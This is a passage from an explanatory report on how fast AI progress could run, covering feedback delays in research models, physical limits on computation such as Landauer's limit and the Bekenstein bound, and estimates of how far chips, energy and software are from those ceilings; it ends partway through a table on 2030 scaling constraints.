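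Hardware rounds are the hardest to shorten. Chan and colleagues note that better chips usually depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years, while developers can use improved software almost at once. Ord says it would take decades to replace extreme ultraviolet lithography, which manufacturers use to print the finest patterns on chips. AI can speed up the design work, but builders still have to put up the factory and install the machines. Growth may even lengthen these rounds. The best guess in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* is that each tenfold increase in a company's stock of compute adds about a year between planning and operation.

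So the fast loops seem to have limited gains, and the loops with the most room for improvement are slow. How they combine is an open question, and outsiders have little data on it. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for main training runs and post-training.

### What a fixed delay does to the research equation

Ord's theorem treats progress as a series of separate steps. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, reach a similar result with the smooth equation that economists use for research. They assume that an improvement enlarges the automated workforce only after a delay D, the time it takes to deploy:

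dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·A(t − D)^λ

As before, λ measures the returns to adding researchers and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Here, the size of the workforce depends on how good the software was D months ago, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on how good it is today.

In this model, any delay above zero prevents progress from becoming infinite in a finite time, no matter how high r is. With a three-month delay, for example, the workforce during the first three months depends only on software that existed before the start, so the workforce and the progress it makes are both finite. That progress determines the workforce for the next three months, which is therefore also finite, and the same reasoning applies to every later three-month period.

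Even with a delay, growth is still extremely fast if r is above 1. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.386, the value from Chan and colleagues' central estimates, the logarithm of A eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. Software that had become a thousand times as efficient as at the start would reach a million times about half a year later, and a trillion times about half a year after that.

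However, growth takes a long time to reach that stage. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the equation without a delay goes to infinity after 19 months. With a three-month delay and the same initial pace, a rough calculation gives software only about 12 times as efficient after 19 months, assuming the workforce keeps its starting size for the first three months. In practice, this slower start may matter more than the fact that the delay prevents growth from becoming infinite.

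Li and colleagues caution that their proof doesn't cover a system with an extra feedback channel that acts instantly. No real channel is instant, since even a small change to a program takes time to write and test. But such quick changes could make progress much faster than the three-month figures imply.

### Fast enough to be dangerous

Anyone worried about an intelligence explosion could reply that none of this is very reassuring, because progress can outrun people without becoming infinite. Two of Ord's examples show that whether progress becomes infinite is a poor guide to how fast it is. In both, let A start at 1 and the first round take a year.

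A process that never reaches infinity can be far more alarming than one that does. In one example, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2 to the power of A. The rounds don't shorten quickly enough for A to reach infinity in a finite time, but after four rounds, in just over two years, A has 620 digits. In the other, round n takes slightly less time, 1/n^1.01 years, and adds only 1/n to A. A reaches infinity in about a century, but after four rounds it is only 3.1.

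It is more useful to ask how much changes in the time people need to respond. To illustrate the effect of a scientific community 100 times as large as the one he knew, Solomonoff asked his readers to imagine relativity, aeroplanes, nuclear fission, lasers and computers all arriving in one year instead of over a century. Chan and colleagues point out that legal and physical safeguards can take years to put in place. If AI doubled in ability every three months, a law that took two years to pass would apply to systems 256 times as capable as the ones its drafters had in mind.

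A minimum round time gives people a period to test each system before the next one arrives. But if overall progress is very fast and the rounds can't get any shorter, each new system has to be a bigger jump from the last. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would take away society's chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability.

Governments or companies could also deliberately set a minimum time for each round. Ord's list of possible restrictions includes enforced pauses and limits on how much capabilities may increase per month. His theorem suggests that pauses alone would be a weak limit. A compulsory three-month gap between rounds would prevent infinite growth in a finite time, but it wouldn't limit how much a company could gain in each round.

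## What limits does physics set on computation?

A computer is a physical object, so the laws of physics limit how little energy it can use, how fast it can run and how much it can store. These limits hold for every design, including any that an AI might invent. They rule out the infinities in the hyperbolic equations, but computation could still grow by many orders of magnitude before reaching them.

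Physicists usually count bits and elementary operations instead of FLOP. A bit is a single 0 or 1, and an elementary operation is a simple step such as flipping one bit. One FLOP takes many of these steps.

### Erasing a bit produces heat

In *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* (1961), Rolf Landauer argued that a computer can't erase information without giving off heat. He imagined a particle that can rest in either of two wells separated by a hill, with the left well representing 0 and the right well 1. To erase the bit, a machine must leave the particle in the right-hand well, wherever it started.

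If the starting position were known, a machine could do this with no net energy use, by pushing the particle over the hill and recovering the energy on the way down. But computers normally apply the same push whatever the data. Without friction, the laws of motion also work in reverse, so two different starting points can never lead to the same end. The machine therefore needs friction to bring the particle to rest in the same place from either starting point, and friction produces heat.

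The minimum amount of heat comes from the second law of thermodynamics, which says that total entropy can't fall. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in. Erasure reduces two possible states to one, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the bit loses. That requires this much heat:

E = kB·T·ln 2

Here kB is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvin, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature (300 K), Landauer's limit is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At this limit, one watt could erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per second.

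Cooling a computer from 300 K to 3 K makes the limit a hundred times lower, but it doesn't save energy on a warm planet. Even a perfect refrigerator would use exactly the energy saved to move the heat into a 300 K room. A computer in deep space could release its heat directly into colder surroundings.

### The 2012 test

Nobody tested the limit for half a century, because such small amounts of heat from a single particle are hard to measure. Bérut, Arakelyan and colleagues (2012), in *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle linking information and thermodynamics*, built a version of Landauer's two wells. They trapped a glass bead two thousandths of a millimetre wide in water, using a laser that switched between two points 10,000 times a second. The bead behaved as if there were two wells separated by a hill, and took about 3,000 seconds on average to jump between them by itself.

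To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the hill, moved the water cell so that the flow dragged the bead to one side, and raised the hill again. They recorded the bead's path with a fast camera and used it to calculate the heat, typically averaging over more than 600 cycles.

Slower erasures produced less heat, and the average heat levelled off at Landauer's limit. For long cycles, the heat above the limit was inversely proportional to the time taken. A few runs gave off less heat than the limit because of random jostling by water molecules, but the average did not fall below it.

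The test's one weakness was that erasure succeeded at most about 95% of the time. Incomplete erasure leaves some information behind, so the minimum heat it requires is lower. By the formula in the paper, a success rate of 90% requires only about 53% of the heat needed for complete erasure. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) attributes the problem to incomplete control over the shape of the wells. In *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014) used feedback to create the wells and confirmed the limit more precisely.

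*Work as a function of protocol duration for the efficient erasure* (2026) cites later tests of the principle by other groups, using magnetic memory, single atoms and superconducting circuits. The limit now has good support from theory and experiment, although some philosophers and physicists have questioned whether Landauer's argument is sound.

### Computing without erasing

Landauer's limit applies only to operations that lose information. One example is AND, which outputs 1 if both inputs are 1 and otherwise outputs 0. If the output is 0, three pairs of inputs could have produced it, so the computer has lost information about which one it received.

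A reversible operation keeps enough information to recover its inputs. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes three bits and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two, which remain unchanged. Applying the gate again restores the original bits.

Landauer knew that such gates were possible but thought they would not make a useful computer, because every step would leave behind extra bits that would eventually fill the machine. Charles Bennett solved this problem in 1973. His computer runs a program reversibly while keeping a record of each step, copies the answer into blank memory, and then runs the program backward to undo the record. This leaves only the input and the answer, without erasing anything.

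In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann wrongly speculated that every logical operation must give off at least kB·T·ln 2 of heat. Landauer (1994), in *Zig-Zag Path to Understanding*, wrote that most of the early, plausible guesses about the physical limits of computing had turned out to be false, and he included his own mistakes.

Reversible computing also has drawbacks. Bennett's simplest method roughly doubles the number of steps and needs enough memory to record the whole computation. The circuits also have to run slowly, because moving electric charge quickly wastes energy even if no information is lost. Correcting errors means erasing the faulty bits, so a machine that makes one error per million operations must dissipate Landauer's minimum energy about once per million operations.

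Experiments support the basic idea. In one described in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019), moving charge without erasing information gave off much less than kB·T·ln 2 of energy. But such experiments are still far from a useful computer. In *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, Markov (2014) reported that reversible superconducting circuits had run below Landauer's limit at 4 K, but apparently couldn't scale to large sizes and were no more practical than ordinary superconducting circuits. He also noted that conventional chips lost 30% to 60% of their energy in wires and the components that boost signals along them, a loss that reversible logic would not fix.

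### Energy limits speed

Even a computer that wasted no energy could not run infinitely fast. For a bit to flip, the system storing it has to move from one quantum state to another that a measurement can reliably tell apart from the first. Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that this takes at least:

τ = h/(4E)

Here h is Planck's constant (6.63 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds), and E is the average energy of the system above its lowest possible energy.

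The proof uses the fact that a quantum state can combine parts with different energies, and that parts with more energy oscillate faster. Suppose a state is an equal mixture of one part with zero energy and another with energy 2E, so the average is E. The first part doesn't oscillate, while the second completes half a cycle in time h/(4E). The state is then fully distinguishable from the original. Margolus and Levitin showed that no other mixture with the same average energy can become fully distinguishable from its original state sooner.

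For example, a system with one electronvolt of energy, a typical amount for an electron in a chemical reaction, needs at least 10⁻¹⁵ seconds to flip a bit, so it can't flip one more than about 10¹⁵ times a second. Moving through a long sequence of different states takes twice as long per step as switching back and forth between two. At that slower rate, each joule allows at most 3 × 10³³ operations a second.

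The computer must have this energy but doesn't have to use it up. Spreading the energy over more components doesn't increase the total number of operations per second, because each component then runs more slowly.

The Margolus–Levitin limit is a mathematical consequence of quantum mechanics. An older limit depends on how widely a system's energy is spread around its average. In *The fundamental limit on the rate of quantum dynamics*, Levitin and Toffoli (2009) showed that the two limits combined are as strict as possible. *Systems that saturate the Margolus-Levitin quantum speed limit* (2025) identifies which systems can run at the Margolus–Levitin limit.

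Hans Bremermann proposed a similar limit in the 1960s by treating all of a computer's mass as energy. Bremermann's limit is now usually stated as mc²/h, or about 1.36 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for one kilogram. The number is reasonable, but his argument for it was weaker. Lloyd reports in *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000) that critics said Bremermann had misinterpreted the uncertainty principle.

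### A one-kilogram computer

Seth Lloyd calculated the physical limits of an "ultimate laptop" with a mass of one kilogram and a volume of one litre. Converting all of its mass into energy would give 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. With that much energy, it could perform at most 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second under the Margolus–Levitin theorem. This is four times Bremermann's limit, mainly because Lloyd uses a different formula for the energy an operation needs.

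Nobody could build anything close to this machine. Nearly all the energy in ordinary matter is in the mass of its particles, and releasing it would turn the laptop into a plasma at more than half a billion degrees, which Lloyd compares to a thermonuclear explosion. The laptop would also have to get rid of its errors as heat. Even if it made only one error in 10 billion operations, about 4 × 10²⁶ watts would have to flow through it, roughly the power output of the Sun.

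Lloyd also considered less extreme and more extreme versions:

| One-kilogram computer | Operations per second | Memory in bits | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary matter, about one bit per atom | 10⁴⁰ | 10²⁵ | Controlling single atoms and moving data in and out |
| All mass converted to energy, in one litre | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 2 × 10³¹ | As hot as a nuclear explosion, with the power of the Sun |
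| Compressed into a black hole | 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ | 3.8 × 10¹⁶ | Evaporates in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds |

The first row is the most relevant to engineering, although it is far beyond anything people can build. Even a machine with a hundredth of that row's memory, 10²³ bits, would take more than 3,000 years to read it in sequence at a trillion bits per second.

Small quantum computers already flip single bits as fast as the energy in each flip allows. They are still far slower than the ultimate laptop because they use only a tiny part of the energy in their mass. Lloyd estimated that, at the pace of Moore's law, computers would take about 250 years from 2000 to match the ultimate laptop, but he thought the trend was highly unlikely to last that long.

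### The limit on memory

A larger or more energetic object can generally store more information. The Bekenstein bound, which the physicist Jacob Bekenstein published in 1981, limits how much can fit into a sphere:

I = 2πRE/(ħ·c·ln 2)

I is the number of bits, R is the radius, E is the total energy including mass, c is the speed of light, and ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. For one kilogram in a sphere of radius five centimetres, the bound is about 1.3 × 10⁴² bits. Lloyd's estimate for the ultimate laptop is only 2 × 10³¹ bits, because he calculated how many states a kilogram of hot radiation could have. The bound is far too high to be a useful estimate for most objects.

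Black holes reach the bound exactly. A one-kilogram black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10⁻²⁷ metres and hold 3.8 × 10¹⁶ bits, or about 4,800 terabytes. Compressing a computer that far would leave it with much less memory, although signals would travel a shorter distance.

Bekenstein argued that if an object holding more information than the bound allows were dropped into a black hole, the total entropy of the universe could decrease. His argument is less certain than those for the other limits because it combines gravity with quantum mechanics, and physicists don't yet have a complete theory of the two together. No experiment has tested the bound directly, but no practical computer would store enough information for this uncertainty to matter.

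### The speed of light

The speed of light matters much sooner, because signals take time to cross a computer. Light travels only about six centimetres in one cycle of a 5 GHz processor, and Markov notes that signals in a chip's wires travel too slowly to cross the whole chip in that time.

Signals take longer to cross larger computers. A signal would need at least 43 milliseconds to cross a computer the size of the Earth, and a component that performed a billion operations a second would complete 43 million of them in that time. Lloyd's ultimate laptop is only ten centimetres wide, but each bit could flip about 10 billion times before a signal crossed the machine. Such a computer is useful mainly for problems that it can divide into separate parts.

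In 1988, the computer scientist David Fisher worked out how this delay limits parallel computing. Suppose a computer is a flat grid of identical units, and a signal can travel a fixed distance in each step. In t steps, a unit can receive results only from units within a distance proportional to t. There are about t² such units, and each has done at most t steps of work, so at most about t³ operations can contribute to the answer. In a three-dimensional grid, the limit is about t⁴.

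A calculation with 10¹² operations needs at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip, or 1,000 steps in a solid block, no matter how many units it uses. These figures leave out constant factors, which depend on the hardware. Markov considers this one of the few fundamental limits reasonably close to what engineers encounter, since communication already slows many parallel programs. The limit depends on the speed of light, which is among the best-tested facts in physics.

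### The whole universe as a computer

Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002), applied the same reasoning to the observable universe. He estimated the energy equivalent of all its matter and multiplied the maximum rate of operations by the age of the universe. He found that the universe can have performed at most about 10¹²⁰ operations since the Big Bang, on 10⁹⁰ bits of memory. Using gravity to store information as well would raise the memory to about 10¹²⁰ bits, if the Bekenstein bound and related ideas apply to the whole universe. The calculation ignores factors of about ten.

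For comparison, Lloyd estimated that all the computers people had ever built had performed at most about 2 × 10³¹ operations, and he deliberately erred on the high side.

Krauss and Starkman calculated in *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004) that the total amount of computation can't keep growing forever, because the expansion of the universe is speeding up. Distant galaxies will eventually move away so fast that nothing can travel between them and us. A civilization that sent out machines in every direction at nearly the speed of light could bring back at most 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules. This is about twice what their simplest model gives, in which only 1/64 of the energy within reach of light could ever return in usable form. The rest is too far away to bring back or is lost on the journey.

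The accelerating expansion also sets a minimum temperature of about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ K. At that temperature, Landauer's limit is 2.6 × 10⁻⁵³ joules per bit. Dividing the available energy by this amount gives about 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits, the most the civilization could process in all of its future.

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law can't continue for more than 600 years, even with the resources of the whole universe. Their limit is about 2⁴⁰⁰ bits, and 400 doublings at 18 months each take 600 years. If the count instead started from Lloyd's estimate of 2 × 10³¹ operations, the limit would allow about 295 doublings, or about 440 years.

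Their result depends on the cause of the acceleration staying constant. If the acceleration grew stronger, the limit would be much lower. Reversible computing could exceed the limit, since the calculation assumes that each bit requires a minimum amount of energy. Krauss and Starkman's earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, described computing with almost no waste heat as the only remaining hope for an endless future. Under certain assumptions about how fast the heat could escape, they found a mathematical solution in which a finite amount of energy supports infinitely many computations.

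### Operations and intelligence

These limits apply to the number of operations, and nobody has a formula that converts operations into intelligence. Better algorithms can get more out of the same computation, as they did when they made it 700 times cheaper to match GPT-2. A computer at the physical limit could therefore become more capable with better software, and it could be useless if nobody knew what to run on it. Krauss and Starkman, who apply their limit to conscious life, similarly acknowledge that nobody understands how consciousness relates to the complexity of a computation.

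Some problems would remain out of reach even at the highest speeds. Suppose a computer has to try every combination of a puzzle's yes-or-no variables. Each additional variable doubles the work. A supercomputer that tests 10¹⁸ combinations a second could finish a puzzle with 84 variables in a year. Lloyd's ultimate laptop, at one operation per combination, could finish one with 193 variables in the same time. A puzzle with 400 variables would have more combinations than the number of operations the observable universe could have performed since the Big Bang.

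A good algorithm can often solve a problem without trying every combination. Computer scientists generally believe that no algorithm is fast in every case for a large class of such problems, called NP-complete. This would follow from P ≠ NP, a conjecture nobody has proved. But even if it is true, an AI wouldn't necessarily need a perfect answer to the hardest cases. Markov points out that fast algorithms can find close to the best route for some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities.

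Turing proved a stronger limit in the 1930s. No program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. A faster computer doesn't remove this limit, but programmers often answer the question for particular programs.

### How useful are the limits to engineers?

Markov argues that most fundamental limits are too loose to be very informative about real computers. He cites physics-based estimates that Moore's law could last another 150 to 600 years (he attributes the lower figure to Lloyd, whose paper says 250). When Markov was writing in 2014, the semiconductor industry expected it to last only another 10 to 20 years, for technical and economic reasons.

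Limits that look much closer can also be misleading, because engineers find ways around their assumptions. The wavelength of light limits how small a spot a lens can produce. By the standard formula, light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres should not be able to print chip features smaller than about 69 nanometres. Manufacturers used it to print features as small as 14 nanometres, partly by distorting the pattern on the mask so that the blurred image came out in the right shape. This was consistent with the laws of physics because the formula had assumed a simpler way of making the image.

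Engineers have also been too optimistic. The industry once forecast 10 GHz processors for a generation of chips that ran at only 3 to 4 GHz, mainly because faster chips would have produced too much heat. The fundamental limits on speed are far above 10 GHz, so engineers could not have foreseen the problem from those limits.

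## How far are today's machines from the physical limits?

AI chips would have to become about three million times as energy-efficient to reach Landauer's limit, the minimum heat a computer gives off when it erases a bit. Companies can also improve AI by using more energy and writing better software. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025), a rough research note from Forethought, estimates how much room is left in all three, setting aside regulation and other human constraints.

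| Source of progress | Room in orders of magnitude | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Chips with today's kind of transistor | 2 | Efficiency can rise about 200-fold |
| Chips at Landauer's limit | 6 in total | Each FLOP erases about 10 bits |
| Energy on Earth | 5 | AI gets a much larger share of a much larger supply |
| Energy from the whole Sun | 9 more | Solar power in space |
| Software | 13 | Comparison with the human brain |

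Gains from different sources multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Software, chips and energy on Earth together allow 24 orders of magnitude more effective compute, or 33 with all the Sun's energy. Forethought has also estimated the software gain at 12 orders of magnitude, but the uncertainty in the software figure is much larger than the difference between that estimate and the one used in these totals.

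### Chips

At room temperature, Landauer's limit allows about 3 × 10²⁰ bit erasures per joule. To convert this to FLOP, Davidson and colleagues considered an operation that takes in two 8-bit numbers and outputs one. This erases at least 8 bits, which they rounded up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The limit is then 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. They estimated that today's chips achieve about 10¹³ FLOP per joule, roughly 6.5 orders of magnitude below the limit.

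That starting figure depends on numerical precision, the number of bits a chip uses for each number. Since the limit assumes 8-bit numbers, it should too. The table below checks the starting figure against the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022, and a 100-megawatt site full of NVIDIA's newer Rubin chips. Each result is the hardware's peak speed divided by the power it draws. The peak speeds come from Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023), and NVIDIA.

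| Precision | H100, chip alone (FLOP per joule) | Rubin, whole site (FLOP per joule) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 1.4 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| 8 bits | 2.8 × 10¹² | 7 × 10¹² |
| 4 bits | – | 1.4 × 10¹³ |

At 8 bits, 10¹³ was more than three times too high for the H100, but it is close to what a Rubin site can do. The columns aren't quite comparable, because AI processors use only about 40% of the power in a data centre, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. Starting from the Rubin figure changes the distance to the limit from about three million-fold to about four million-fold, which hardly matters in an estimate this rough.

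The assumption of 10 erasures is more doubtful, because real circuits do far more switching than that. Ho and colleagues studied CMOS, the type of transistor circuit in nearly all current chips, and divided the energy cost of an operation into two parts:

energy per FLOP = Q·N + C·L·N·V²

The first part is the energy used to switch transistors, where Q is the heat from each switch and N is the number of switches. The second is the energy used to charge the wires between them, which depends on the wires' capacitance per metre (C), the length of wire per switch (L) and the voltage (V).

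A very simple circuit for multiplying two 4-bit numbers needs about 300 transistors. Typically about a tenth of them switch at a time, so Ho and colleagues took 30 switches as the minimum. Their maximum was 3,000, to allow for the circuits that control the calculation. They assumed that each switch would give off between 10 and 350 times Landauer's minimum, because a transistor that used much less energy would be unreliable. They assumed a voltage between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, compared with about 0.7 today.

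They then drew random values from these ranges many times and calculated the efficiency for each combination. The central estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule at 4 bits. Since the energy needed for multiplication rises roughly with the square of the precision, this corresponds to 2.9 × 10¹⁴ at 16 bits, or 207 times the H100's efficiency. One standard deviation is a factor of about five, so the range is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency.

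A Rubin site is about 180 times below the limit at 16 bits and 340 times below it at 4 bits. The gap is wider at 4 bits because lower precision saves less energy in real chips than the square rule predicts. A 200-fold improvement is still a reasonable summary of the room left at either precision.

A chip at this transistor limit would still be about 25,000 times less efficient at 8 bits than Forethought's figure for Landauer's limit. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, an 8-bit operation needs about 1,200 switching events instead of 10 bit erasures, which accounts for a factor of 120. Each switching event also uses about 60 times Landauer's minimum energy for erasing a bit. Most of the remaining gap comes from the wires and the way the uncertainties combine.

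Closing that gap would require a different kind of hardware. Ho and colleagues' limit does not cover light-based connections, processors that compute inside their memory, carbon nanotubes or reversible circuits. Some of these may work well, but we can't tell from the history of transistor improvements how quickly that would happen.

Even the transistor limit may not affect costs for some time. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and would use about $3,000 of electricity over five years. Chips could therefore become much cheaper before energy became the main expense. After that, the price of electricity would set a minimum cost for computation.

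### Energy

Davidson and colleagues estimated that AI chips used 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity and that this share could grow about 100-fold. They also estimated that solar power on Earth could increase the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. Multiplied together, these increases give a factor of about 300,000, or between five and six orders of magnitude.

AI has probably used up some of this room already. According to Epoch AI, AI data centres had about 30 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025. Running them all at full power would take just under 1% of the world's electricity generation, which averages about 3,500 gigawatts. Actual use is lower, since Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) puts all data centres together at around 1.5%. But if AI's share is already close to 1%, it can grow only 10- to 35-fold before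 it reaches 10% to 30%, which reduces the room by up to one order of magnitude.

The 3,000-fold increase in supply is a physical ceiling that no one has a plan to reach. Increasing today's electricity supply that much would require capturing about 6% of all the sunlight that reaches Earth, and doing the same for all the energy people use would require about a third. The other nine orders of magnitude come from sunlight that misses Earth, which receives only about one part in two billion of the Sun's light. Capturing the rest would require machinery around the entire Sun.

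### Software and the brain

Physics sets no useful limit on how good software can become. A fixed set of computers can run only a finite number of programs, but that number is too large to be informative. Davidson and colleagues therefore began with the human brain, which shows that learning can take far less computation than AI training does.

One comparison assumed that a person's brain performs about 10²⁴ FLOP over a lifetime of learning, or 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for about 30 years. It projected that GPT-6 would take 10²⁹ FLOP to train, assuming the step from GPT-4 to GPT-6 would be as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4. That is five orders of magnitude more than the brain uses.

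They then added 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for improvements beyond the brain. People spend little of their lives on focused study, and much of their learning material could be better. Brains also have to fit biological constraints, and people have to coordinate through language. Adding this range to the first five orders of magnitude gives 9 to 17, with a midpoint of 13.

The training figure turned out to be far above anything published. Even after the release of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the largest known training run in Epoch AI's records is still xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them. In *Model Size Scaling in 2023–2031*, a post on LessWrong, Vladimir Nesov estimates that the largest run of 2026 took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, probably for Anthropic's Mythos 5. He is an outsider, and his estimate is based partly on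 indirect evidence about the companies' data centres.

| Training run | FLOP | Gap to the brain (orders of magnitude) | Total room for software | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought's assumed GPT-6 | 10²⁹ | 5.0 | 9–17 | 13 |
| Nesov's estimate for 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 3.1 | 7–15 | 11 |
| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 2.7 | 7–15 | 11 |

Replacing the assumed run with a real one therefore reduces the room for software improvement by about two orders of magnitude. Part of that reduction may come from progress made since the estimate, which brings software closer to the limit without changing the limit itself. If software efficiency tripled each year, it would have improved about sixfold between February 2025, when the note came out, and autumn 2026.

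The comparison makes sense only if the trained model is about as capable as a person. A weaker model would need more computation to match a person, so the true gap would be larger, and for a stronger model it would be smaller. Today's systems outperform most people at some tasks and fail at others that people find easy, so no single gap is correct. The figure for the brain is also uncertain. If a brain performed 100 times fewer operations than Forethought assumed, the gap would be two orders of magnitude larger.

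Energy use also suggests that AI has a lot to gain from learning more efficiently. A brain runs on about 20 watts. If it performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP per joule, only about four times as many as a Rubin site at 4 bits. But running a brain for 30 years takes about 5 megawatt-hours, less than half the electricity an average American uses in a year. Epoch AI compares the energy for Grok 4's final training run to what a town of 4,000 Americans uses in a year. Even counting only the town's electricity, the training run used about 9,000 times as much energy as the brain. If these figures are roughly right, the brain's main advantage is that it needs far less computation to learn.

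The 4 to 12 orders of magnitude beyond the brain are the weakest part of the estimate. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson said he had asked various people for their guesses and then had others review the results. He called the limits "especially speculative" and agreed that a much wider range would be fair. The midpoint of 13 is therefore just the middle of a range of guesses. The claim that software can improve well beyond today's level is more plausible, since people learn with so much less computation and there is no reason to think evolution produced the best possible learner, but how far it can improve is unknown.

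### How long would it take to use up the room?

How soon AI reaches a ceiling depends on how fast it is progressing. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) measured chips at 16-bit precision. At 40% a year, efficiency doubles about every two years and rises tenfold in 6.8 years (log 10 / log 1.4). An older Epoch AI estimate had AI chips doubling in efficiency every three years, so a tenfold gain would take about 10 years.

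The 40% rate still looks about right. If processors also used 40% of the power at H100 sites, whole-site efficiency rose by about 30% a year at 16 bits and nearly 60% a year at 8 bits between the H100 and Rubin. Part of the faster gains came from designing chips for low-precision arithmetic. Chipmakers can't get much more from cutting precision, since they can halve it only twice more, from 4 bits to 1.

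*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of software progress, which range from just under threefold to fourfold a year. The table below uses threefold and assumes that AI's energy use doubles every year, as the power used to train leading models has.

| Ceiling | Yearly growth | Years per order of magnitude | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's transistors (207-fold) | 1.4 times | 6.8 | 16 |
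| Landauer's limit (3 million-fold) | 1.4 times | 6.8 | 44 |
| Energy on Earth (300,000-fold) | 2 times | 3.3 | 18 |
| Energy from the whole Sun (another billionfold) | 2 times | 3.3 | 30 more |
| Software (13 orders of magnitude) | 3 times | 2.1 | 27 |

Counting from the H100's launch in 2022, chips would reach the transistor limit around 2038. The fivefold uncertainty in that limit moves the date by only about five years either way. Steady doubling also implies that AI could use the Sun's entire output within 48 years. This is not a serious forecast, and mainly shows how strange the results of steady doubling become over a long period.

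Errors in estimating the ceiling matter even less when growth is faster. Epoch AI estimates that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, which is a tenfold increase every 1.4 years. Forethought's limits for chips and energy on Earth leave room for about 12 more orders of magnitude of raw computation, which would last 17 years at that rate. If the true ceiling were ten times higher or lower, computation would reach it about 1.4 years later or earlier.

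A change in the growth rate has a much larger effect. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. If training compute grew at that rate instead, the same 12 orders of magnitude would last 30 years, which is 13 years longer. Gaining those 13 years at the faster rate would require raising the ceiling more than a billionfold.

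Training compute probably can't keep growing much faster than the supply of chips. Epoch AI found that longer training runs have contributed about a third of the growth since 2018, but companies have little reason to keep lengthening them. *Slowdown After 2028* projects that growth in training compute will become three to four times slower after 2027–2029, so a tenfold increase would take four to six years. Nesov also estimates a slowdown, from a 15-fold increase between 2026 and 2028 to an 11-fold increase over the following three years. By those numbers, a training run as large as Forethought's assumed GPT-6 would not happen until about 2030.

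AI could also speed up growth. If automated research improved software at ten times today's rate, the 27 years in the table would shrink to less than three. The energy used per AI task is already falling much faster than chips improving by 40% a year could explain. IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that better software and hardware together have recently cut energy use per task at least tenfold a year.

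### Why progress could stop much sooner

Tim Dettmers, an AI researcher, argues in a passage reproduced in *Quoting Tim Dettmers* (2025) that people who write about superintelligence tend to treat hardware and scaling as abstract ideas, forgetting that "computation is physical". Forethought's estimate includes physics, but it doesn't fully answer this criticism, because a computer operating at Landauer's limit may be consistent with the laws of physics even if nobody ever finds a way to manufacture one.

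Davidson and colleagues accept that progress could slow long before it reaches any of these limits, because of diminishing returns, regulation or something else. Processor speeds and population growth both slowed for reasons unrelated to their ultimate limits, so knowing how far away those limits were would not have helped anyone predict when growth would slow.

Exponential growth can't continue forever, but if today's machines are still 10 or 20 orders of magnitude from the physical limits, it doesn't follow that AI progress must end soon. Someone who expects progress to stop within five years needs to identify a nearer obstacle.

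The transistor limit is the only one of these ceilings that chips might reach within about ten years. At the low end of Ho and colleagues' range, where efficiency can rise only 40-fold above the H100, chips would reach it around 2033. If chips then stopped becoming more efficient but everything else behind the current trend continued, training compute would still grow about 3.6-fold a year instead of fivefold, provided that companies could find the electricity.

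## Which practical limits would AI meet first?

The supply of chips and memory will probably be the first physical limit on AI, and both were already scarce in 2026. Money could run short at about the same time, because companies already spend so much on AI that they can't keep multiplying their spending for long. In 2024, electricity had looked like the first limit.

That earlier ranking comes from Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, a 2024 study. Training compute was then growing about fourfold a year, a pace that would lead to a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2030, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's. Epoch AI estimated the largest run that each of four constraints would allow by then:

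| Constraint | Largest run in 2030 (FLOP) | Supply assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ | 1 to 5 gigawatts |
| Power across many US sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ | 2 to 45 gigawatts |
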